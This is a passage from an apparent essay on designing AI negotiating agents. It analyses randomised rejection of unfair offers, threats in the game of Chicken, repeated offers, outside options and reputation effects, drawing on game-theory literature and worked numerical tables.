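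Another commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why the responder should settle for half, and suggested accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share offered. The proposer would then do best to offer two thirds of the money, but the agent would accept that offer only 44% of the time and average $2.96, less than the $5 from a fair split. A greedy agent could raise its average by always accepting two thirds and adjusting its other acceptance probabilities to match. But that would be an unfair demand, and a proposer could respond with the same kind of randomised refusal.

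People punish low offers more harshly than the randomised rule requires. Among the Californian students described earlier, an offer of $3 earned the proposer only $3.15 on average, compared with just under $5 under the rule. Responders also earned less because of the harsher punishment, averaging $1.35 from these offers instead of $2.14.

Yudkowsky suggests that people may be giving the proposer roughly as much, on average, as the proposer offered them. That fits offers of $2 and $3 well, but people are more forgiving than this at $4. This is clearest among students who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions whose intuitive answers are wrong. By his reading of a graph, they accepted $4 92% of the time. A proposer would average $5.52 by offering them $4 and $4.95 by offering $5, so a proposer could exploit this group by offering $4, even though the group punished lower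 offers heavily.

The randomised rule should have an exception for offers of zero, which it would accept almost half the time if applied literally. CORE Econ reports that none of the Kenyan farmers or US students accepted such an offer. Always rejecting zero is the better policy, because it costs the responder nothing and deters the proposer completely.

These group figures do not show that individual people randomise, because fixed cut-offs that differ from person to person would produce the same acceptance rates. A proposer who meets one stranger at random faces the same odds in either case, but one who meets the same person repeatedly could discover a fixed cut-off and offer exactly that.

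### When the agent misjudges the surplus

Suppose the agent thinks it is dividing $10, but the surplus is really $8. A proposer who knows this offers $4, an even split. The agent believes the proposer is keeping $6 and rejects the offer one time in six, so each side averages $3.33 instead of $4. The randomised rule still limits the damage considerably, because a fixed threshold of $5 would have rejected the fair offer every time.

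The mistake is more serious if the proposer knows the agent's rule. The agent set its odds to deter someone who would keep 6 dollars after offering 4, but this proposer would keep only 4 and so loses less when the agent refuses. The next table gives the average gains, again with the proposer's first, when the surplus is 8 and the agent believes it is 10. In the last two columns, the agent is harsher and squares its usual probability of acceptance.

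| Offer | Usual odds | Average gains | Squared odds | Average gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 3.00 and 5.00 | 100% | 3.00 and 5.00 |
| 4 | 83% | 3.33 and 3.33 | 69% | 2.78 and 2.78 |
| 3 | 71% | 3.57 and 2.14 | 51% | 2.55 and 1.53 |
| 2 | 63% | 3.75 and 1.25 | 39% | 2.34 and 0.78 |
| 1 | 56% | 3.89 and 0.56 | 31% | 2.16 and 0.31 |

With the usual odds, the agent's error reverses the incentive the rule was supposed to create, so the proposer gains more the less it offers. Squaring the odds restores the incentive, and the proposer does best by offering 5 dollars. But that is more than the agent's fair share of the 8 dollars, and the agent rejects the truly fair offer of 4 almost a third of the time. Harsher odds therefore protect an agent that overestimates the surplus, but they also hurt counterparties who are honest about it. That protection may be one reason people are harsh in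 ordinary life, where they seldom know exactly how much there is to divide.

Underestimating the surplus does less harm to the incentives. If the agent believes the surplus is 10 dollars when it is really 12, it always accepts an offer of 5, which is a dollar less than its fair share. The proposer keeps 7 dollars from that deal and would average only $6.67 by offering 4, so it has no reason to go lower. When the evidence leaves a range of possible values, an agent should probably lean towards the smaller surplus, but it should not lean so far that counterparties can easily profit by pretending there is little to share.

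Correcting the estimate before answering is better still. An agent that rejects an offer of 4 dollars one time in six because of an outdated price list could have asked about the price first.

### Applying the rule to threats

A 2024 extension of the rule covers threats as well as prices. Its example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If both go straight, they crash and each gets −100. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0. If the fair arrangement is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, each driver averages (5 − 1)/2 = 2.

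Now the other driver refuses the coin toss and announces that it will go straight. It gets 5 if the agent swerves, −100 if the agent doesn't, and 2 from the fair arrangement. The limit is therefore

(2 + 100)/(5 + 100) = 102/105, or about 97%.

If the agent swerves 97% of the time, the other driver averages 1.85 and would have done better with the coin toss. So the agent can give in to the threat almost every time and still make the threat unprofitable. With this rule the agent averages about −4, compared with −100 if it never swerves.

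But the agent would have lost only 1 by always swerving. The extra loss comes from occasional crashes, which deter threats but are terrible for both sides. Because the formula ignores the agent's own losses, it would still give 97% if the agent lost 10,000 in a crash instead of 100. The agent's average result would then be about −301. A designer might reasonably decide that no amount of deterrence is worth a 3% chance of losing 10,000, and have the agent always yield or stay out of such games.

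How often the agent can swerve also depends on how much the other driver would lose in a crash. If the other driver would lose only 10, the agent could swerve at most 80% of the time. If the other driver would lose nothing, the limit would be 40%. The agent must refuse to swerve most often when the driver making the threat has the least to lose, even though the agent's own loss from a crash stays the same.

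### When the agent doesn't know the counterparty's payoffs

To use the formula, the agent needs at least a rough idea of T, d and F. According to the advice accompanying the 2024 extension, an agent with no information about the other side's payoffs should never give in to a threat. An agent with some information can give in with a probability low enough to be sure it isn't rewarding the threat.

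Buyers and sellers rarely know each other's costs exactly, so an agent that rejected every low offer when it was unsure of those costs would in effect be using a fixed threshold, and would lose worthwhile deals. For ordinary prices, the agent doesn't need to be this strict. If an even split is fair and the agent never agrees to a loss, the counterparty can gain at most the whole surplus, which is twice its fair share. An agent that accepts an unfair offer just under half the time therefore never gives the counterparty more, on average, than a fair deal would, however large the surplus is.

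With a little information, the agent can safely accept an unfair offer more than half the time. Suppose the firm's agent knows only that the forklift is worth between $5,000 and $7,000 to its owner. At an asking price of $8,700, the limit on the acceptance rate is 54% if the true figure is $5,000 and 59% if it is $7,000, so accepting just under 54% of the time is safe across the whole range. This deters the owner only if the agent also recognises a fair price. An agent that overestimates the surplus will sometimes reject the fair price too, and the owner may then do better by asking the unfair one.

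There is no such minimum for threats. As the counterparty's payoff from conflict approaches what it would get from a fair deal, the limit on how often the agent can give in falls towards zero. If a driver somehow got 1 from a crash instead of −100, the agent could swerve only 25% of the time. An agent that can't rule out such a driver has to refuse most of the time to be sure of removing the incentive to threaten, and it suffers the full harm of the resulting crashes. The advice not to give in is therefore more dangerous to follow for threats than for prices, even though it is easier to defend.

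The agent should first check that the demand is unfair. A lender that will repossess a house unless it receives the agreed mortgage payment is asking for the deal both sides already made. In this case T equals F, so the agent should pay.

### Making the dice binding

If an agent randomly draws "reject" for an offer of 4 dollars, it would gain 4 dollars by ignoring the draw and accepting. An agent that can draw again, or decide afterwards that the draw didn't count, will therefore end up accepting every offer. The designer has to fix the odds in advance and make the first draw final.

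*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes one attempt to use the rule at work. The writer, who led a risk analytics team at a financial technology company, told their boss before a pay review how likely they were to stay after each possible rating: 100% for the top rating, 90% for an average one, 70% for a below-average one and 50% if the company put them on a performance improvement plan. The rating was average, and the writer rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. This was a looser version of the rule, because the writer did not base the odds on an estimate of what each rating was worth to the company. It is also a single case, and the roll did not require the writer to resign.

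The boss didn't see the roll. The writer had offered to prove that the roll was honest by fixing the source of randomness in advance with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a secret number. Anyone who later learns the number can recompute the code and check that the number hasn't changed. The company thought this was unnecessary.

An AI agent could do the same with every offer. It would need one further safeguard, because if it picked the secret number alone, it could pick one that gives the result it wants. The counterparty could add its own random number after seeing the code. If the two numbers together determine the roll, neither side controls the result.

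A counterparty may still object to the roll even with proof that it was honest. One reader commented that the pay negotiation worked because the company was used to thinking in probabilities, and that colleagues elsewhere might see the writer as someone who plays nasty games when they don't get their way.

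## Counteroffers, repeated offers and other trading partners

Even if an agent randomises honestly, the risk of rejection doesn't deter a counterparty that can simply make another offer. The odds in the randomised rejection rule are based on the assumption that a rejection ends the talks and leaves the proposer with its no-deal payoff. In many real negotiations, a rejected proposer can raise its offer, wait, or take the same offer to someone else.

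### How a second try defeats the rule

Suppose an agent and a proposer are dividing 12 units, and a fair share is 6. The agent judges each offer separately and accepts an offer of k units with probability just under 6/(12 − k). The proposer opens with 1 unit and adds a unit after every rejection until the offer reaches 6, which the agent always accepts.

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance the talks get this far | Chance of acceptance | Adds to proposer's average |
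|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 100% | 55% | 6.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 45% | 60% | 2.73 |
| 3 | 9 | 18% | 67% | 1.09 |
| 4 | 8 | 6% | 75% | 0.36 |
| 5 | 7 | 1.5% | 86% | 0.09 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.2% | 100% | 0.01 |

The agent's odds make every offer worth about 6 units to the proposer at the moment of making it: 11 × 6/11, then 10 × 6/10, and so on. If the proposer has only one try, it gains nothing by being unfair. Here it averages 6 units from the first offer alone, and in the 5 cases out of 11 where the agent says no, it gets to make another offer worth 6. The total is

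6 × (1 + 5/11 + 2/11 + 2/33 + 1/66 + 1/462) = 72/7,

or about 10.3 units, which leaves the agent with 1.7.

If the proposer keeps offering 1 unit without ever raising its offer, the agent accepts after fewer than two tries on average, and the proposer keeps 11. An agent that forgets the offers it has rejected is therefore as exploitable as one that accepts everything.

The agent's mistake was to set d, the proposer's payoff after a rejection, to zero in the limit on the odds, (F − d)/(T − d). If the proposer can come back with a fair offer and knows the agent will take it, d equals F, the proposer's gain from a fair deal. The limit is then zero, so the agent can't safely accept an unfair offer at any odds above zero.

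### Which offer to roll for

Readers of the 2024 extension of the rule noticed this problem and argued over how to fix it. One suggestion was that after rejecting an unfair offer, the agent should refuse all later unfair offers from the same proposer. This stops the climb from 1 to 6, but the proposer still has one profitable move. With 10 dollars to divide, the proposer offers 1 dollar, which the agent accepts just under 56% of the time. If the agent refuses, the proposer offers an even split. The proposer averages about $7.20 this way, and the agent about $2.80. To prevent this, the agent would have to refuse the even split as well and lose a fair deal.

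Another suggestion was to always reject the opening offer from the kind of counterparty that improves its offers. The agent then explains its randomised rule and warns that if the rule rejects the next unfair offer, the talks are over. This costs little if the counterparty makes another offer, but it is expensive if the first offer was final, as with a shop that has a fixed price and a queue of customers. An agent that rejects a final offer of $4 gets nothing, while the randomised rule would have earned it $3.33 on average.

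A third approach is to haggle first and roll only once, on the counterparty's last offer. The agent rejects early offers and makes counteroffers that favour itself until the counterparty stops changing its offer. This seems the best of the three approaches for ordinary purchases, though the agent should make clear that its own high opening demand is negotiable. Otherwise, a counterparty with the same rule might treat that demand as final and unfair, and roll on whether to reject it.

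A counterparty can call an offer final and then make another. The agent can allow for this by estimating r, the chance that the counterparty would return with a fair offer after a rejection. If the counterparty gets nothing when there is no deal, its expected payoff after a rejection, d, becomes rF, where F is its payoff from a fair deal. For an offer of $4 out of $10, the agent can accept at most 83% of the time if the counterparty will never return, 71% if it returns half the time, and 33% if it returns nine times in ten. The agent can lower r by refusing to reopen talks, provided the counterparty believes the refusal.

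The message format can help with this. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes rules for bargaining over Agent2Agent, a messaging standard Google introduced for AI agents. An agent can send an offer, an acceptance, or a rejection that ends the talks. The parties fix the deadline at the start and can't change it, so both know which offer is the last. An agent must also state a reason if it worsens its own terms twice in a row, which would at least make a proposer whose offers climb from 1 to 6 explain the change. But the rules apply only within one negotiation, and a rejected proposer might still open another.

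### When a better offer reflects new information

A ban on reopening talks also shuts out counterparties who have an honest reason to return. For example, the forklift is worth $9,000 to the firm and $6,000 to its owner. The owner believes another buyer will pay $8,000, so it asks the firm for $8,500, an even split on that belief. The agent doubts the story, decides at random whether to reject the offer, and walks away. The other buyer then drops out, and the owner returns asking $7,500. The new price is fair, and if the agent refuses it, the $3,000 surplus from the trade is lost. But an owner who had invented the other buyer would behave the same way.

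Neither the reader who raised this objection nor anyone else in the discussion could suggest a strategy that lets an owner return to the negotiation honestly without also rewarding dishonest returns. Part of the problem can be solved with evidence. If the owner can show the other buyer's written offer and its withdrawal, the agent can recalculate the surplus and start again, because the first price was based on a factual mistake.

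If the agent can't check a returning proposer's story, it can demand better terms. Suppose it accepts a returning proposer's offer only if it gets 6 dollars out of 10. The proposer then gets 4 dollars after a rejection, so d is 4, and the agent can safely accept an opening offer of 4 dollars up to half the time and an offer of 1 dollar up to a fifth of the time. This saves some of the deals that would otherwise be lost, but it doesn't answer the objection, and honest counterparties also pay the extra dollar.

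A slow reply may also be honest evidence of a low valuation, because a buyer who values a good highly loses more from delay than one who values it little. Wickelgren, in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, shows that a seller can be worse off for having the option to stop bargaining and sell on the open market. The option makes it harder for a low-value buyer to reveal its low valuation by delaying, so high-value buyers no longer always accept the seller's offer at once. An agent that ends talks early may lose useful evidence.

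### Delay as the penalty

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) analysed bargaining in which a rejection never ends the talks. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a surplus until one accepts. The only penalty for disagreement is delay, and each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now.

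Call the share that a proposer can secure x. A responder that rejects an offer becomes the next proposer and secures x one round later, which is worth δx today. It therefore accepts δx or more and refuses anything less. The proposer offers exactly δx and keeps the rest, so

x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ).

If the two sides are dividing $10 and δ = 0.9, the first proposer keeps $5.26 and the responder gets $4.74. At δ = 0.99, the split is $5.03 to $4.97. The responder accepts the first offer, so neither side loses anything to delay.

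Suppose the proposer offers $1 instead, with δ at 0.9. The responder rejects it and in the next round keeps $5.26, which is worth $4.74 today, the same as the offer it should have received. The proposer gets $4.74 one round late, worth $4.26, so its low offer has cost it a dollar. In general, the proposer loses a fraction 1 − δ of the surplus.

When rejection ends the talks, an agent that has randomly drawn "reject" would still gain by accepting. In Rubinstein's model, the responder refuses low offers because it does better by refusing, so its threat needs no commitment or reputation. An agent should therefore prefer to keep bargaining when delay reduces the counterparty's payoff. If two programs trade offers every second, δ is very close to 1, and a proposer loses almost nothing by making a low offer that is refused. It then has reason to try one if it has even a slight hope that the agent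 will accept.

Delay also favors the more patient player, whether or not the resulting split is fair. With discount factors δ₁ and δ₂, the first proposer gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂) of the surplus, which is 71% when δ₁ = 0.9 and δ₂ = 0.8 and 36% when the two values are swapped. Rubinstein also considered players who each pay a fixed cost per round. The first proposer then takes the whole surplus if its cost is lower than the other player's, but gets only an amount equal to the other player's cost for one round if its cost is higher. A firm that urgently needs a forklift can expect a poor price from this kind of haggling, and nothing in the model implies that the price is fair.

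The results also depend heavily on the order of moves. *ECO2030* (Osborne, 2018), a set of lecture slides, adds one counteroffer to the ultimatum game. If money keeps its full value in the second round, the responder takes everything, because its counteroffer is the last offer. If second-round money is worth only a fraction δ₂ as much to the responder, the first proposer must give it δ₂ of the surplus and keeps the rest. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) lets both players publicly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. As the possible number of rounds grows and the cost of commitment shrinks, the players' shares approach the reverse of what they would be without commitment, and the second mover gets 1/(1 + δ), where δ is the discount factor.

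People don't follow Rubinstein's model exactly. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. The model that fitted the results included a bias towards refusing unequal offers, so an agent that calculates its offers from patience alone should expect some refusals.

### When the counterparty can go elsewhere

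Suppose the proposer can get 3 of the 10 dollars by dealing with someone else, while the agent has no other partner. A deal between them now adds only 7 dollars to what they would have anyway. If they split that gain evenly, the proposer gets 3 + 3.50 = $6.50 and the agent $3.50. An offer of $2 is still unfair, and the limit on accepting it is

(6.5 − 3)/(8 − 3) = 70%.

An agent that didn't know about the $3 would use the acceptance odds for a fair share of $5 and accept $2 up to 62.5% of the time. The proposer would then average about $6.13 from offering $2, even though these odds sound stricter, because it collects $3 whenever the agent refuses. It would average $5.69 from offering the fair $3.50, and $5 from offering $5. The agent's odds therefore reward lower offers, just as they do when it overestimates the surplus.

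Some economists disagree with the $6.50 figure. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argue that an outside option should make no difference unless the bargainer would take it. A proposer that can expect $5 from this deal has no reason to leave for $3, so its threat to leave is empty and the split stays even. If the proposer could get $6 elsewhere, the agent would have to match that and keep $4. In their experiment, this prediction did well against the conventional one, which divides the gain over the outside options.

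The choice makes a large difference to how often the agent can accept a low offer. If the fair division is still $5 each, the agent can accept an offer of $2 at most (5 − 3)/(8 − 3) = 40% of the time, instead of 70%. The outside option still enters the formula as d, because a proposer that the agent turns away collects its $3.

According to Osborne, which figure applies depends on how talks can end. If they may collapse for reasons that neither side controls, what a player would get after a collapse always affects the deal. As the risk of collapse in each round becomes small, the players end up splitting the gain over those fallback payoffs, which gives $6.50. If talks end only when somebody chooses to leave, an option worth less than the expected deal does not affect the outcome, which gives $5. A designer might use $6.50 for a counterparty whose other buyer could call at any moment, and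 $5 for one that can keep its alternative open while it bargains.

A randomised rule does not deter greedy offers if the fair deal gives the proposer exactly what it could get elsewhere. Suppose both amounts are 6 dollars, so F equals d. A proposer whose greedy offer is rejected still gets 6 dollars, so any chance of acceptance makes the offer worth trying, and the agent has to reject every offer below 4 dollars. The agent can leave itself room to randomise by offering the proposer slightly more than its outside option.

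Watson, in *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options*, shows that an outside option can hurt the party that holds it. In one example, a manufacturer and an inventor have a product worth 10. Their existing contract lets the manufacturer produce at any time, paying the inventor 9 and keeping 1. Without the contract they would split the 10 evenly, but with it, one equilibrium gives the manufacturer only 1, even though nobody can force it to produce. If both expect the manufacturer to produce after any failed round of bargaining, the inventor has no reason to accept less than 9. The outside-option principle, which Binmore and colleagues defend, can fail in this way when the option gives the two parties together nearly as much as a new deal would.

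### The same small deal from several sellers

An agent might answer a low price by selling less instead of rolling a die. Say a buyer wants 100 boxes of paperclips, each worth $10 to it and $4 to the seller. At the fair price of $7, the buyer would gain $300. The buyer insists on $6, so the seller agrees to supply only 50 boxes. The buyer now gains $200, so its demand seems to have cost it $100.

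But if the buyer can get the same offer from another seller, it ends up with 100 boxes at $6 and gains $400. The two sellers together earn $200 instead of $300. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* warns about this case and says that the seller has to count the buyer's other opportunities when it works out whether an unfair deal leaves the buyer worse off than a fair one.

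Randomising doesn't solve this by itself. A buyer that needs only one item can approach three sellers in turn, offering each $1 of a $10 surplus. If each seller independently accepts just under 56% of the time, the buyer gains about $8.20 on average. This is the repeated-offer problem spread across several sellers, and it occurs even though each seller remembers its own refusals perfectly.

Each seller can correct its acceptance probability by setting d to what the buyer would get from the next seller. If the next seller would agree to an even split and switching costs the buyer 50 cents, d is $4.50. The limit on the acceptance probability then drops to 33% for an offer of $4 and 11% for an offer of $1. When switching costs nothing, the limit is zero. Easy switching also changes what is fair. With one buyer and two identical sellers, the Shapley value gives the buyer $6.67 of the $10 and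 each seller $1.67, because the buyer needs only one of them.

The buyer's alternative is hard to calculate because the price at another seller depends on what the buyer could get from this one. *Nash bargaining with endogenous outside options* (Talamàs, 2019) models markets in which every outside option is itself a bargain with someone else. As the obstacles to bargaining disappear, the model settles on a single set of payoffs, so this circular problem has a solution in theory. An agent in a real market will probably do better to start from recent prices at other sellers.

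### Strategies from automated negotiation

Computer scientists have written negotiating programs for decades, and many include rules for when to concede. Albayaydh and Zhao trace one common approach to Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings, who in 1998 introduced functions that calculate the next offer from the deadline and the other side's behaviour. In a purely time-based version, the agent starts with a high demand and lowers it as the deadline approaches.

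A schedule that lowers the agent's minimum each round deters low offers only while that minimum stays at or above the agent's fair share. Suppose the agent insists on $7 out of $10 in the first round and lowers its minimum by 50 cents each round, reaching $3 in the ninth. A counterparty that knows the schedule can wait until then and keep $7. Even if each round of delay reduces the value by 2%, that $7 is worth $5.96 to the counterparty at the start, more than the $5 it would get from an immediate even split. If the agent stops lowering its minimum at $5, the counterparty gains nothing by waiting past the fifth round.

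Many programs also refuse any deal worth less than their *reservation value*, which is what an agent gets if the negotiation fails. This doesn't deter unfair offers, and neither does any other rule that accepts every deal better than no deal.

Other programs model the opponent. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) calculates the best sequence of offers for an agent with a private reservation value, a deadline, and an estimate of how likely the opponent is to accept each offer. The algorithm repeatedly adds the offer that most improves the agent's expected result. The agent then makes the offers in order from most to least preferred.

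A better fallback can make a riskier offer worthwhile. In one example, Bo can suggest one restaurant to Ace. Sushi is worth 0.9 to Bo, with a 20% chance that Ace accepts. Italian food is worth 0.5, with a 40% chance, and fast food is worth 0.3, with a 90% chance. If Bo has nothing to eat at home, fast food is the best suggestion, with an expected value of 0.27. If Bo has a frozen meal worth 0.2, sushi is the best suggestion, with an expected value of 0.34, compared with 0.29 for fast food.

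The calculation treats Ace's chances of accepting as fixed, so it is useless for deterrence. If Ace has a record of always refusing sushi and Italian food, Bo's best suggestion is fast food again, and Ace benefits from being stubborn. Florijn and colleagues cover only which offers to make, not which to accept, but an acceptance rule based on the same kind of fixed estimates would have the same weakness. To deter low offers, a program must account for how its own rule will change what the opponent does.

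A much older strategy does deter them. In 1930, the economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed that the side with more to lose from failed talks should make the next concession. Each side takes what it would lose by accepting the other's current offer and divides it by what it would lose if the talks failed, and the side with the lower result concedes. If the agent asks for 5 of 10 dollars and the counterparty offers 1, accepting would lose the agent 4 of its 5 dollars, or 80%. The counterparty would lose 4 of the 9 dollars it is asking for, or 44%, so it has to concede. The counterparty has to concede whenever it offers less than 5, so an agent asking for an even split never has to.

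If the counterparty won't improve its offer, this approach amounts to a fixed threshold, and both sides lose the whole deal. The agent could recover part of that loss by choosing at random, once, whether to accept the final offer, with a probability that accounts for the counterparty's other trading partners and the chance that it will return.

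## Reputation for rejecting unfair offers

So far, rejecting an offer has only cost the agent money. If later proposers hear about a rejection and offer more because of it, the agent can earn that money back.

### When a rejection pays for itself

Suppose an agent meets a series of proposers, each with 10 dollars to divide, and all of them offer 2. If the agent rejects one offer, every later proposer will offer 5. The rejection costs 2 dollars now and brings in 3 dollars more from each later deal. Let δ be what a dollar from the next deal is worth today, allowing for delay and for the chance that there is no next deal. The later gains are worth 3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³ and so on, which adds up to 3δ/(1 − δ). The rejection pays if

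3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 0.4.

At δ = 0.4, all of the agent's future deals together are worth only two thirds of one deal today, so very little future business is enough to justify the rejection. If only one rejection in five becomes known, the expected gain falls to a fifth, and δ must be at least 0.77. This minimum is the same whether the agent stops after one unnoticed rejection or keeps rejecting until somebody notices, because each rejection gives up the same amount and has the same chance of being noticed.

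The next table repeats the calculation for other offers. "Deals needed" is the number of later deals, at today's value, that would offset the loss from one rejection.

| Offer rejected | Gain per later deal | Deals needed, all rejections known | Lowest δ | Deals needed, one in five known | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 3.3 | 0.77 |
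| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 7.5 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 20 | 0.95 |

Slightly unfair offers are the most expensive to deter through a reputation for rejecting them. An agent that rejects 4 dollars gives up almost a full share to gain one dollar per later deal. If few people hear about the rejection, the agent needs 20 later deals to break even. A firm that buys parts every day might make that many, but a firm that buys a forklift every few years won't.

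The calculation assumes that offers would have stayed at 2 dollars without the rejection, that the rejection doesn't scare anyone away, and that its effect never fades. If proposers forget after one deal, rejecting 2 dollars is profitable only when δ is at least 0.67, and rejecting 3 or 4 dollars is never profitable. The calculation also assumes that a single rejection convinces everyone who hears of it, which needs its own explanation.

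### Why later proposers would believe it

Reinhard Selten argued that reputation shouldn't work when the number of encounters is fixed. In his example, a chain store faces one possible competitor in each of its markets, one after another. The store can start a price war with a newcomer, which hurts both, or share the market. In the last market, the store has no later newcomers to deter, so it shares. The last newcomer knows this and enters whatever happened before, so a price war in the second-last market would achieve nothing either. The same reasoning runs back to the first market. By this logic, a responder facing 100 proposers would accept 2 dollars from every one.

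Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that the result changes if newcomers think there is even a small chance that the store profits from fighting. An ordinary store then has a reason to imitate a tough one, because the first time it gives way, everybody learns that it is ordinary. Let b be what a newcomer gains if the store gives way, and 1 − b what it loses if the store fights. In their equilibrium, a newcomer with n markets left to play, including its own, stays out if it thinks the chance of a tough store is greater than bⁿ.

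An ultimatum game with only two possible offers, 5 dollars and 2 dollars, has the same structure. A proposer who offers 2 instead of 5 gains 3 dollars if the responder accepts and loses 5 dollars if the responder rejects, so b is 3/(3 + 5), or 3/8. If proposers see a 10% chance that the responder is built to reject 2 dollars, only the last two will offer 2. If they see a 1% chance, only the last four will, so a responder facing 100 proposers gets at least 96 fair offers. Proposers could easily see a 1% chance that an AI agent is built this way, since they know its operator could have fixed its rule in advance.

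Kreps and Wilson assume that the store gains more from deterring one newcomer than it loses in a fight. An offer of 2 dollars meets this condition, because the responder gains 3 dollars from deterring one such offer and loses 2 by rejecting one. An offer of 4 dollars doesn't, because the responder would lose 4 to gain 1.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result with a different assumption about what newcomers doubt. Their newcomers know that fighting costs the firm money, but think there is a small chance that it follows a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing, so they use its past behaviour to predict what it will do next. The firm will accept larger losses to protect its reputation when it is more patient and has more markets left to defend. As the newcomers' doubt shrinks towards zero, fights become very rare,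 but the prospect of one still keeps newcomers out. Milgrom and Roberts also consider an endless series of markets, which is closer to the break-even calculation above. Deterrence is then possible even if newcomers have no doubt about the firm, but so are many other outcomes, so an agent can't assume that proposers will react to a rejection.

The agent's prospects are worse when it deals with the same counterparty repeatedly. In a second model by Kreps and Wilson, a single newcomer can try repeatedly to enter the market and has its own reputation to protect. Each side may then keep fighting, hoping the other gives up first, even when both are almost certain to lose money in the short run. Two firms whose agents both try to look tough could end up in the same position.

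### How much a reputation can secure

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a more general result than the chain-store models, which cover one particular game. A player's Stackelberg payoff is the most it could earn by publicly committing to a fixed action. If opponents believe there is any chance that the player is committed to the action that would earn this payoff, a sufficiently patient player earns almost this payoff or more in every Nash equilibrium. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* shows that the guarantee is generally lower when the opponent also stays for the whole series of games.

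Like other forms of commitment, a reputation supports greedy demands as well as fair ones. A responder in the ultimatum game would rather be known for rejecting anything below 9 dollars than anything below 5.

Levine and Fudenberg add that the result needs changing when players don't move simultaneously, because different plans may look identical from outside. Bargaining has this problem. If an agent that would reject 2 dollars deters low offers so well that every proposer offers 5, its record is the same as that of an agent that would accept 2.

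A reputation for randomising can be worth as much as one for a fixed action. Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, extended reputation theory to players whose opponents see only noisy signs of their actions. Pei (2022), in *Reputation for playing mixed actions*, explains that under these results a patient player can secure the payoff from committing to a randomised strategy, as long as the opponents' payoffs depend only on the two sides' actions.

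Pei shows that this can fail when the patient player also knows something that matters to its opponents, such as how safe a product is. In one example, a patient firm can count on a payoff of at least about 1 if the committed type it imitates always makes a high effort. If that type sometimes makes only a moderate effort, however rarely, the firm may get no more than 0.75. Each action can change what customers believe about both the product and the firm's commitment. A seller's agent that knows the condition of a used car might have the same difficulty, since buyers could take each acceptance or rejection as a hint about the car.

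Reputations can also fade. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2002) studies a player who would gain in the short run by dropping the behaviour it is known for, and whose opponents see its actions imperfectly. Once opponents are convinced that the player is committed, one small lapse hardly changes their beliefs, so the player can profit from it. The lapses add up, and in the long run opponents almost surely learn that the player was never committed. An agent following a randomised rule faces the same temptation, because one extra acceptance looks like chance.

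This argument applies only to an agent that can depart from its rule, because an agent whose software actually enforces the rule has no lapses for opponents to discover. Cripps and colleagues suggest that long-lasting reputations need a continuing source of uncertainty, such as a player whose type can change. Operators can replace the model behind an agent overnight, so counterparties have reason to keep watching it.

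### Fair offers in a population with memory

The players in these models reason about each other, whereas those in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) copy whatever has earned the most. Each of 100 simulated players had two numbers, the share it offered as proposer and the smallest share it accepted as responder. In each generation, each player played about 50 rounds in each role with randomly chosen partners. Players that earned more left more offspring, which inherited both numbers with small random changes.

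When nobody learned about past deals, offers and demands both fell close to zero. Nowak and colleagues let a fraction of the population hear about each accepted offer. Proposers who had heard about a responder offered either their usual amount or the lowest amount they knew it had accepted, whichever was smaller. One time in ten, proposers also tried a slightly lower offer to look for lenient responders. As more players heard about each deal, offers rose towards half, with demands slightly below them, even though the same two players never had to meet twice.

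A smaller version of the game with only high and low offers helps explain why. Suppose everybody offers the high amount. Tough players, who would reject a low offer, then earn exactly as much as lenient players, who would accept one, so the number of lenient players drifts up and down by chance. Once there are enough lenient players, players who make low offers do well and take over. Information about who is lenient prevents this drift. If proposers offer known lenient players a little less, tough players earn more than lenient ones even while most offers are fair, and the number of tough players recovers.

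The size of the effect depends on the starting population. Suppose the high offer is 4 dollars out of 10, and every player either offers and demands the high amount or offers and accepts the low one. Without information, low offers win if more than 60% of players start with them. If information lowers the average offer to lenient players by 2 dollars, that threshold rises to 80%.

Nowak and colleagues got fair splits partly by ruling out greedy strategies, in which a player demands more as responder than it would keep as proposer. They report that without this restriction, and with perfect information about responders, proposers end up offering almost everything. This agrees with the theory of patient players, in which a reputation also makes greedy demands believable.

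In the simulation, accepted offers become known, and accepting a low one does lasting damage to an agent's reputation. This is a problem for an agent using the randomised rejection rule, which accepts even very low offers more than half the time. The agent seems easy to exploit to a proposer who hears only about the acceptances.

### Checking a randomised rule

Even a proposer who sees the whole record learns the agent's rule slowly. If an agent accepts offers of 4 dollars with probability 5/6, the chance that it accepts n of them in a row is (5/6)ⁿ. This chance is still 5.4% after 16 offers and falls below 5% at the 17th. So for a long time, the record of an agent that follows the rule can look exactly like the record of one that accepts everything. Worse offers reveal the rule sooner because the agent rejects them more often. With offers of 1 dollar, six would be enough to bring the chance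 below 5%.

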